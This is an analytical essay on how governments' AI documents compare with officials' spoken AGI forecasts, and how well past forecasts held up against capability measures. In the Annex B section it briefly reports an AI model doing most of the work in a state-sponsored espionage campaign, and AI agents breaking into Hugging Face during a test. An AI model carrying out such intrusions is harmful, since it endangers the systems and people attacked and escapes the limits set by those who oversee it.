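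In Annex A, the UK government called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, provided developers still had the data, computing power, money and skills they needed. It added that it was not clear which abilities would appear, or when. This forecast is hard to dispute but gives planners little to act on. The main summit paper went further, stating that advanced general-purpose agents could arrive "in the not too distant future", but it noted in the same sentence that people disputed the timing.

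One way to test such sentences is to ask what would prove them wrong. No outcome would contradict "may continue", and "increasingly capable" would be false only if progress stopped completely. A department could plan around a statement that AI will probably be able to run month-long projects by 2030, because it is specific enough to turn out false.

### Does the drafting earn its keep?

The best argument for the term "frontier AI" is that people who disagree about AI's future can use it to work together on current systems. The experts British officials consulted in 2023 gave dates for AGI ranging from 2025 to never, and the officials expected people to dispute whether any given system qualified. It is much easier to agree on which few models are the best this year. Both Biden and Trump used the term in their orders, though their administrations agreed on little else about AI. With this term,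 Biden could give agencies 120 days to build tests for frontier models without first settling an argument about AGI.

The claim that such wording lasts is weaker. EU lawmakers first defined AI systems in a way meant to be neutral about technology and focused on how people use them. When ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, they added a parallel set of rules for general-purpose models, with thresholds based on computing power, which departed from the neutral approach, according to *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. The original definition still covered ChatGPT, but the rules attached to it did not deal with what was new about the technology.

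The stronger objection is that terms such as "frontier AI" let agencies put off decisions that depend on timing. NSM-25 partly supports this. In it, Biden set deadlines for testing models but none for planning computing facilities, although how large those should be depends on what AI will be like in ten years. He may have had other reasons for setting no planning deadline, such as leaving room for different missions, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

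The Commission's dilemma is a clearer case. Whether it should raise the threshold, or keep it and hire enough staff to supervise tens of models, depends partly on how fast AI will progress. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, raising the threshold tenfold would make up for only 17 months of growth, and the Commission might do better to hire more staff. If growth slows, a single increase could last for years. The Commission has not had to take a position on this, because the law allows it to wait.

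Still, people noticed that the EU's threshold was out of date because governments, scientists and journalists could compare 10^25 with new models and complain. Nobody can do that with "near the cutting-edge of performance", which is as accurate now as when Biden signed it, although the models it refers to have changed enormously. A number that will certainly become wrong can therefore be better for holding a government to account than a phrase that can't. Such a number is a worse basis for a criminal penalty or an expensive duty, because companies would bear the consequences of the error until it was corrected.

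Governments can use terms that are easy to agree on, such as "frontier AI," and still require officials to forecast what AI will be able to do. A little-noticed provision of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Department of Energy to build tools that could assess both AI systems and "near-term extrapolations" of their capabilities. Officials could do this without agreeing on a definition of AGI or a date for it, but they had to write down what they expected the next models to be able to do.

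## Do officials expect AGI sooner than their documents say?

Some officials have given forecasts aloud that they would not put in writing. Joe Biden's advisers talked about extremely powerful AI arriving within a few years, but the firmest wording in NSM-25, his national security memorandum of October 2024, was "may continue". Trump administration officials have usually been more sceptical in their remarks than in their documents. Men who signed or shaped the Action Plan have been much more dismissive of AGI than the plan's promise of a new industrial revolution would suggest.

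Remarks like these should be discounted somewhat. An adviser can speak on a podcast without other offices' approval, so the remarks may reflect only the adviser's own view. Serving officials speak for a president or prime minister. Former officials can be franker, but they have a record to defend and no longer see the government's information.

### What Biden's advisers said

The boldest American statement came from Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, six weeks after he left the White House. Klein (2025) interviewed him for *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a New York Times podcast published on 4 March. Buchanan disliked the term AGI but thought systems that fit it would quite likely appear during Trump's presidency. He said the Biden team had been building a foundation for "something that was coming" after it left office, which the next team would have to deal with.

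One former adviser could not establish the claim in the episode's title. Klein also relied on unnamed sources, including laboratory staff and former White House officials, who had told him that AGI would arrive in Trump's term. Outsiders can't check what these sources knew, and people who are alarmed about AI are more likely to call a journalist than people who aren't. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a lot but thought Klein was far too certain that it was imminent.

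Klein asked Buchanan why the government had done so little if something so enormous was two or three years away. Almost everything it had asked of companies was voluntary. Buchanan answered that a person can see from the trend that the technology is "coming pretty soon" and still not have a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. He thought officials should understand what they were doing before they acted. He also thought export controls on chips were worth having early because they gained time, and that bodies such as the AI Safety Institute would give the next team something to work with.

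This is a fair defence of cautious measures, but it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks AGI is likely within four years, because a small institute testing models that companies volunteer is little preparation for it. The defence also doesn't explain the wording of NSM-25, since Biden could have ordered the same tests and added that some of his advisers expected AGI before 2029.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is the more useful source because he was formally responsible for preparing the memorandum and spoke about AI both before and after he left office. A week before his term ended, reporters asked him to name the greatest threat to national security, and he chose the "breathtaking speed" of AI over China and Russia, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). A few days later he called Axios to warn that the next few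 years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe, as *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported. Neither warning gives a date for any level of AI, but both are more urgent than the memorandum he had helped produce three months earlier.

Sullivan was more precise in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution (dated to August 2025 by 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach*). He called transformative AI within the next couple of years a "distinct possibility" and said the government had to make policy on that basis. But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very able people disagreed about how much still had to happen first, a reason he had also given officers in October 2024. When forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, he shared it widely and asked people how accurate it was. Some technologists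 told him it was totally credible, and others were less convinced.

Sullivan's opinion seems to have changed little when he left office, which suggests that he had not been hiding a more confident one. In 2022, two years before NSM-25 left AGI out, he ran a planning exercise from the White House Situation Room on an AI arms race with China. Its possible outcomes included the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*.

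The memorandum understated Sullivan's view mainly by leaving out how far AI might go. The word "may" is reasonable for something distinctly possible, and a drafter who shared his opinions could have kept it and written that AI may become transformative within a few years.

### Doubters behind an optimistic plan

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, signed the Action Plan in July 2025. On 9 August he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He also said that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself" (Lichtenberg, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, 2025).

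Sacks argued that five American companies kept overtaking one another and that their best models scored about the same, whereas pessimists had expected one model to improve itself so quickly that it left every rival behind. Models also needed a lot of prompting and checking, and in his view they were "still at zero" in setting their own goals. He added that the race was very dynamic and the situation could change.

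He gives good evidence against a runaway leader, but it has little bearing on the pace of the whole field. If five companies were all two years from AGI, their models would also have similar scores and overtake one another every few months. His point about goals is more relevant, although a system could do most office work while people still chose its goals.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further the same month. He wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". The Milken Institute calls him a key architect of the Action Plan, so his statement is about the most direct public evidence of what its makers thought. The timing partly explains his view, since OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who expected a breakthrough. But critics replied that OpenAI had given the GPT-5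 name to a cheap, fast model, while another of its models had recently reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One disappointing release also can't refute a forecast of AGI in 2030, even if it can refute one for 2025.

A month later, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan described the race much as the Action Plan does, as a contest to spread American technology, which doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. His conduct in office was more cautious than his post. Before he left at the end of June 2026, he helped arrange early government access to models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. He could have thought AGI was distant and still wanted to know whether the next model was dangerous.

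The two administrations' advisers also commented at different times. Buchanan spoke in March 2025, while the industry was still confident about AGI, and Sacks and Krishnan wrote in August, after that confidence had faded. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes how quickly this happened. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company knew how to build AGI, but by that summer he was calling the term "not a super-useful" one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in April that AGI would arrive in three to five years, but by summer he was urging people to stop fixating on superhuman AI.

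That can't fully explain the difference, because Sullivan also spoke in August and still called transformative AI a distinct possibility. The policies officials had to defend probably mattered too. Sullivan's chip controls make most sense if powerful AI is fairly near. The Trump administration wanted to sell American technology widely and avoid new regulation, which are both easier to justify if powerful AI is further off.

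Other senior officials have mostly spoken about matters that don't require estimating when AGI will arrive. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. Emil Michael has complained that the Pentagon has used too little AI. Jay Clayton's best chance to give an estimate will be the Super Intelligence Force's report, due on 1 February 2027. Trump has dismissed the worry that AI could threaten humanity's existence, but has repeated other people's view that it will matter more than the industrial revolution.

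### Vance and the robots

Vice President JD Vance has said more about advanced AI than Trump has, and his position has hardened. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the United States would pause if AI escaped human control, Vance was willing to discuss the question but said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

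By September 2026, Vance was saying that he saw no evidence AGI would destroy human life and that slow intrusion on people's privacy worried him far more, according to Arvinte (2026), *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea*, a Romanian report of his interview with the New York Post. He also doubted that robots would take all the jobs. Two weeks later, at the White House, he dismissed fears of Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

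The vice president's warning about hacking fits Trump's June order on early access to new models. Neither he nor the order gives a timeline for AGI.

Vance expects AI to change the economy a great deal. At Samford University in Alabama on 1 December, he said robots wouldn't steal all of Americans' jobs but "could turn us into wage slaves in our own country", according to the Cyprus Mail's *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026). In the September interview he had compared AI with the industrial revolution, which he argued had produced inequality that helped to cause fascism and communism in Europe. With that comparison he is describing something close to transformative AI, even if he thinks people will stay in charge of it.

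In the same speech he said "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine", and that man must control the robots. According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he was using "superintelligence" as the administration's new name for all AI. If so, his remark isn't a prediction of machines far more capable than people.

### London and Brussels

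British officials have stayed closer to their documents. In a speech on 26 October 2023, the week before the Bletchley Park summit, then prime minister Rishi Sunak described the loss of control to "super intelligence" as the most unlikely but extreme case. He told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen. The papers his government had just published made much the same points.

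Sir Patrick Vallance went a little further in May 2023, a few weeks after he stepped down as the government's chief scientific adviser. He told MPs that AI's effect on jobs could be as big as the industrial revolution's. He gave no date, and one of the five scenarios his former office produced that autumn was about job losses.

In a television interview in June 2023, Matt Clifford, then an adviser to Sunak, said that the models he expected within about two years could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks that killed many. He put the arrival of AI more intelligent than people in that time at the very optimistic end of the range. Some headlines made his warning about particular dangers sound like a two-year deadline for humanity, and Clifford complained that they missed how widely opinions differed. His AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 says experts expect "rapid progress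 to continue" but gives no dates.

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, has given the clearest date of any serving leader. On 20 May 2025 she told a conference on the EU's budget that officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The Commission's plan, published a month earlier, had already tied a leap towards AGI to the next generation of models, and she now specified a year. In November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the remark, objecting that the Commission, when asked for its evidence, had pointed to statements by the heads of AI companies.

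| Speaker | Date | In office? | On timing | Compared with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford | June 2023 | Yes | Dangerous cyber and biological abilities in about two years | Bolder than his 2025 plan |
| Sunak | October 2023 | Yes | No date, not worth losing sleep over | Much the same as the summit papers |
| Sullivan | January 2025 | Yes | The next few years are decisive | More urgent than NSM-25 |
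| Buchanan | March 2025 | No | AGI quite likely before January 2029 | Much bolder than NSM-25 |
| Von der Leyen | May 2025 | Yes | Near human reasoning in 2026 | A little bolder than the Commission's plan |
| Sullivan | August 2025 | No | Distinctly possible in a couple of years, not certain by 2030 | Bolder than NSM-25 |
| Sacks | August 2025 | Yes | AGI is "overhyped" | More sceptical than the Action Plan |
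| Krishnan | August 2025 | Yes | Imminent AGI "proven wrong" | More sceptical than the Action Plan |
| Vance | September 2026 | Yes | No date | Much the same as Trump's orders |

### Which explanations fit?

Sincere disagreement among officials is the best-supported explanation for what the documents leave out about AGI. Sullivan described this disagreement while he was in office and again after he left, when he no longer had a text to negotiate. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Action Plan, found a similar split among officials in the Trump White House. A government whose advisers put AGI anywhere from 2027 to never can't publish one date without overruling some of them. But it can publish the range, as British officials did in 2023, so disagreement better explains why a document gives no date than why it omits AGI altogether.

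The need for agencies to agree probably accounts for much of the rest. NSM-25 gave orders to many departments, and both Buchanan and a skeptic at the Pentagon could accept its phrase "may continue". Ball cleared the Action Plan in pieces, so no agency had to take a view on AGI. This explanation is weaker where one person controls the text. Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in his own name and wrote boldly about the next decade of warfare, but still left out AGI.

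Classification explains less than many people assume. The 2022 exercise shows that officials discussed AGI in private while saying little about it in public. But when Sullivan described how he formed his opinion, he listed the heads of the leading laboratories, sceptical technologists, investors and academics, and mentioned his own agencies mainly in connection with adopting AI. A journalist could have consulted most of the same people. Secrecy rules would stop Sullivan from revealing a classified estimate, but they wouldn't require him to call the experts divided if he knew of evidence that settled the matter.

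Fear of alarming people is harder to judge, since anyone acting on it would be unlikely to admit it. Trump's advisers regard pessimism as harmful, and in January 2026 Sacks warned that it could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). That is a motive for keeping AGI out of a plan meant to encourage investment. Clifford's experience with the headlines gives British officials a reason too. Biden's team had another, because a written forecast of AGI would have helped Beijing argue that the chip controls were meant to hold China back, a purpose Sullivan denies. But causing alarm was not Sullivan's chief worry, since he phoned reporters with a warning about catastrophe while he was still in the White House.

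There is little sign that legal caution keeps AGI forecasts out of official documents. A company challenging a new rule might quote such a forecast in court, or a campaigner might cite it to argue that an agency had ignored a known danger. But none of the officials quoted here gives this as a reason, and governments regularly publish uncertain forecasts about economies and rival armies.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

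Most of these speakers benefited from the view they expressed. Buchanan and Sullivan wanted their successors to keep the chip controls and the AI Safety Institute, and both look more valuable if AGI is close. Von der Leyen was arguing for a budget flexible enough to respond to surprises, and a forecast that had moved from 2050 to 2026 was a good example. Officials also get many of their expectations from company heads, who want to sell shares and, lately, to voice their own fears.

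The incentives on the other side are just as strong. Fortune (2025) describes Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios as leading advocates of rapid deployment with minimal regulation, a policy that is much easier to defend if AGI is far away. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and suspected them of wanting protection from antitrust law. He has a point about some of them, but a company can want protection and still be right about the danger. Vance is also a likely candidate for president in 2028, and voters who fear for their jobs may prefer a candidate who promises that robots won't take all the jobs.

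Denials can benefit companies as well as politicians. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, accused Altman of disowning the term AGI to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building towards it. Tegmark also has a stake in the debate, and Altman had a simpler reason to lower expectations in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just fallen short of them.

Officials' remarks deserve the most weight when they don't help the speaker's case. Sullivan declined to give a firm date, even for 2030, although one would have strengthened his argument for chip controls. Even though Vance wanted less regulation, he said that frontier models were already a cybersecurity risk.

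## Have the documents' expectations held up?

Few official expectations about AI are specific enough to check. The best candidates are the 2023 Bletchley Park summit papers, including Annex B, which looked ahead to 2025, and the forecast in NSM-25 of October 2024. Checking them requires a measure of how fast AI has improved since they were written, and the best-known measure is becoming unreliable at the top of its range.

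### Measuring progress

That measure is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant experience on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR put it at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so it doubled roughly every four and a half months. The Government Office for Science quoted nearly the same figures in its 2026 scenarios but dated the GPT-4 figure to March 2024, a year too late, which makes the rise look much steeper than it was.

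The 12-hour figure is rough. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few are hard enough to test a strong model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The early part of the rise is also less impressive than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours. About 40% of the doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 fall in that easy range.

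In an update METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on work a computer can check, but lagged on work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

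The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch AI's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's own version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The index is useful for comparing rates of progress, but a point on it doesn't correspond to any particular ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics.

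AI agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of about two or three hours inside OpenAI, when METR's benchmark had already given 12 hours to an eight-month-old model. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening and that forecasters should stop extrapolating from benchmarks. OpenAI's staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, so its figures are imperfect too. Even so, success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so both kinds of evidence show fast progress.

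### The British assessment to 2025

The easiest document to grade is the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, because its analysts gave dates and tied their wording to probabilities. According to the UK government's press release, they drew partly on intelligence assessments. Four of their claims can be checked, if "by 2025" means by the end of that year:

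| Possible event | Analysts' wording | Implied odds | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of technological development slows | Unlikely | 25–35% | No |
| Developers release larger, better language models | Almost certain | 95–100% | Yes |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | 10–20% | No |
| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% | Not quite |

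All four events turned out the way the analysts thought more likely. This is a good result but a weak test, because judging the analysts properly would take dozens of such claims. Even if their odds were exactly right and the events were independent, all four would turn out that way only about 40% of the time, so a single surprise would not have shown that the analysts were wrong.

The forecast that fully automated hacking was "unlikely by 2025" came closest to failing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign, with people making only a few decisions in each intrusion. The analysts didn't define "fully", so the forecast had arguably already failed. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. A minister who took the forecast to mean that the problem was many years away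 would have been poorly prepared.

The claim about open-source models was correct, as the leading commercial models stayed ahead in 2025. However, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaply trained model that January, and the Government Office for Science writes that China has since become the leader in open models and ended America's uncontested lead in AI. For a government worried about misuse, the size of the gap between open and commercial models matters more than which is ahead.

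Other claims in Annex B could hardly have turned out wrong. Analysts wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware with generative AI, but did not say less likely than what. They thought synthetic media "could" make up a large proportion of online content by 2026, and were almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. They also judged it highly likely that governments would lack full insight into companies' progress, a useful warning that still applies.

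### What the 2023 papers got right and wrong

In the main summit paper, the UK government thought rapid progress was likely to continue for several years, and it has continued in the three years since. The reasoning has held up too. Officials argued that problems with one source of progress would probably not stop the others. When developers began to get less from pre-training in 2024, they got more from post-training, and the models kept improving. However, the paper was wrong to describe pre-training as the stage at which a model learns most of its core abilities.

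The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* cites an estimate that demand for high-quality text would exceed supply by 2026, which "could hamper" better models. Progress didn't slow that year, whether or not developers have run short of text. Annex A also says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta would probably build frontier models, perhaps joined within 18 months by Amazon and Apple. Such a list is more useful to a planner than a general remark about competition because it can be checked. Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, but Apple has not produced a leading model, and the list includes no Chinese company. Officials allowed that methods needing much less computing power could change this outlook, which is roughly what DeepSeek showed.

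Officials' expectations about AI's abilities were correct but too cautious. They reported that some experts expected models to handle more kinds of data, adapt to individual users, write longer texts, solve harder mathematics and analyse data, and all of that happened. But agents also began to work alone for hours, which was a bigger change. Officials knew of early agents such as AutoGPT, which often got stuck, and listed more autonomy among the things that future systems would need. They did not forecast when it would come, and their scenario about highly capable agents has these emerging only in the late 2020s.

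### Did the drivers in NSM-25 abate?

In October 2024, Biden signed a statement that the drivers of AI progress showed "little sign of abating", which was a claim about conditions at the time. Within two months it looked doubtful for one of his four drivers, larger sets of training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that December that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet. The claim held up better for the other three drivers. The largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Chips kept improving, and better algorithms made post-training more productive.

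The most direct recent check comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though their understanding changed several times and they had little confidence in this conclusion. Those three factors cover most of Biden's list.

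METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers were sure that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. They attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but were very unsure of that number. Biden had not listed AI's contribution to its own development among the drivers of progress, though British officials had discussed the possibility in 2023.

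Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report as proprietary. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish nevertheless agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The OpenAI version of Epoch's index shows a pace only about 17% above Epoch's estimate of the trend. Biden's claim about the drivers has held up for two years, but there is only limited, suggestive evidence that they have strengthened.

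### 2027 or 2050?

Current forecasts differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its dates several times this year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but said it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to such a system.

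Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. They deserve some credit for changing their minds when their forecast failed, but one heavily redacted report is a narrow basis for such a large change. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in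 2027 below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert puts AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, both assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is no harder than beating top experts at virtually everything, so definitions don't explain a difference of more than 20 years. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and the Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. People who trust benchmarks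 therefore have reason to expect AGI before 2050, though those who give more weight to real work, as Naam does, have reason to doubt 2027.

Nearly every government planning horizon falls between the two forecast dates. Britain's computing target and scenarios end in 2030, as does the period of reporting that NSM-25 required. Canada's goals are for 2031 and 2034, the British defence vision is for 2035, and Japan's investment projection runs to fiscal 2040. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI better than top experts could arrive near the start of most of these plans, while on the panel's it would arrive after all of them had ended. A plan to 2030 that ignores AGI is therefore sensible if the panel is right, but badly mistaken if the AI Futures Project is.

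### Which British measures pay off either way?

Suppose British ministers in December 2026 consider two futures, one in which AI can do almost all office work by 2028 and one in which this happens in 2050. Some of their existing and possible measures would turn out as follows:

| Measure | If 2028 | If 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix weaknesses in public computer systems | Pays off if they finish in time | Pays off |
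| Test new models at the AI Security Institute | Pays off | Pays off, because hacking is already a danger |
| Secure lasting access to foreign models | Vital | Useful, because suppliers can already cut off access |
| Expand AI degrees from autumn 2027 | Mostly wasted | Pays off for about 20 years |
| Set up income support for mass unemployment among office workers | Vital | Mostly wasted for now |

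The first three are worth doing on either forecast. The case for the degrees depends on how likely each forecast is. Suppose a three-year course costs £60,000, including the student's lost earnings, and raises what the graduate produces by £10,000 a year. A student who starts in 2027 graduates in 2030. If AI takes over the work in 2050, the course returns about £200,000. If it does so in 2028, the course returns roughly nothing. Ignoring interest, the degree is worth the money if ministers think the 2050 forecast has more than a 30% chance of being right. Someone quite worried about 2028 could therefore still approve it, though shorter courses would reduce the loss if AI did take over the work that early.

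Income support looks different because most of its cost comes late. Drafting a law and working out how to pay people quickly might cost a few million pounds, while the payments would cost billions. Ministers could therefore prepare the scheme now and begin payments only if office jobs started to disappear. This is close to thezvi's test for a good plan, which must not assume there is plenty of time but must still work if the crucial events come after 2027.

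### What a gradable forecast would look like

An official forecast can be tested only if it specifies an ability, a deadline, a probability and who will judge the result. For example, officials could forecast a 40–50% chance that, by the end of 2028, the AI Security Institute will have tested a model that completes half of a fixed set of month-long software projects unaided.

Cotra, who now works at METR, provides a good example from outside government. In January 2026 she forecast the longest time horizon METR would have measured by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast was much too conservative. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 included all three of her numbers, so METR's test was becoming too imprecise to show whether her forecast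 was right. Officials who make such forecasts should name a second measure in advance in case the first stops working.

One measure governments could forecast is AI agents' success rate on companies' real work. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March, and it supports a legal requirement for laboratories to publish indicators of this kind. A government could check a forecast of next October's figure within a year, but it would need some way to stop companies from changing which tasks they count.

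Annex B comes closest to such a forecast among the American, British, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, French and EU documents. It gives dates, probabilities and named abilities, but its definitions are too imprecise to settle an argument, and the abilities it covers fall well short of AGI. Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning "already next year", a deadline that expires this month, but she gave no test for it. Her supporters can point to mathematics and programming, while her critics can point to the evaluations that METR's staff found useless.
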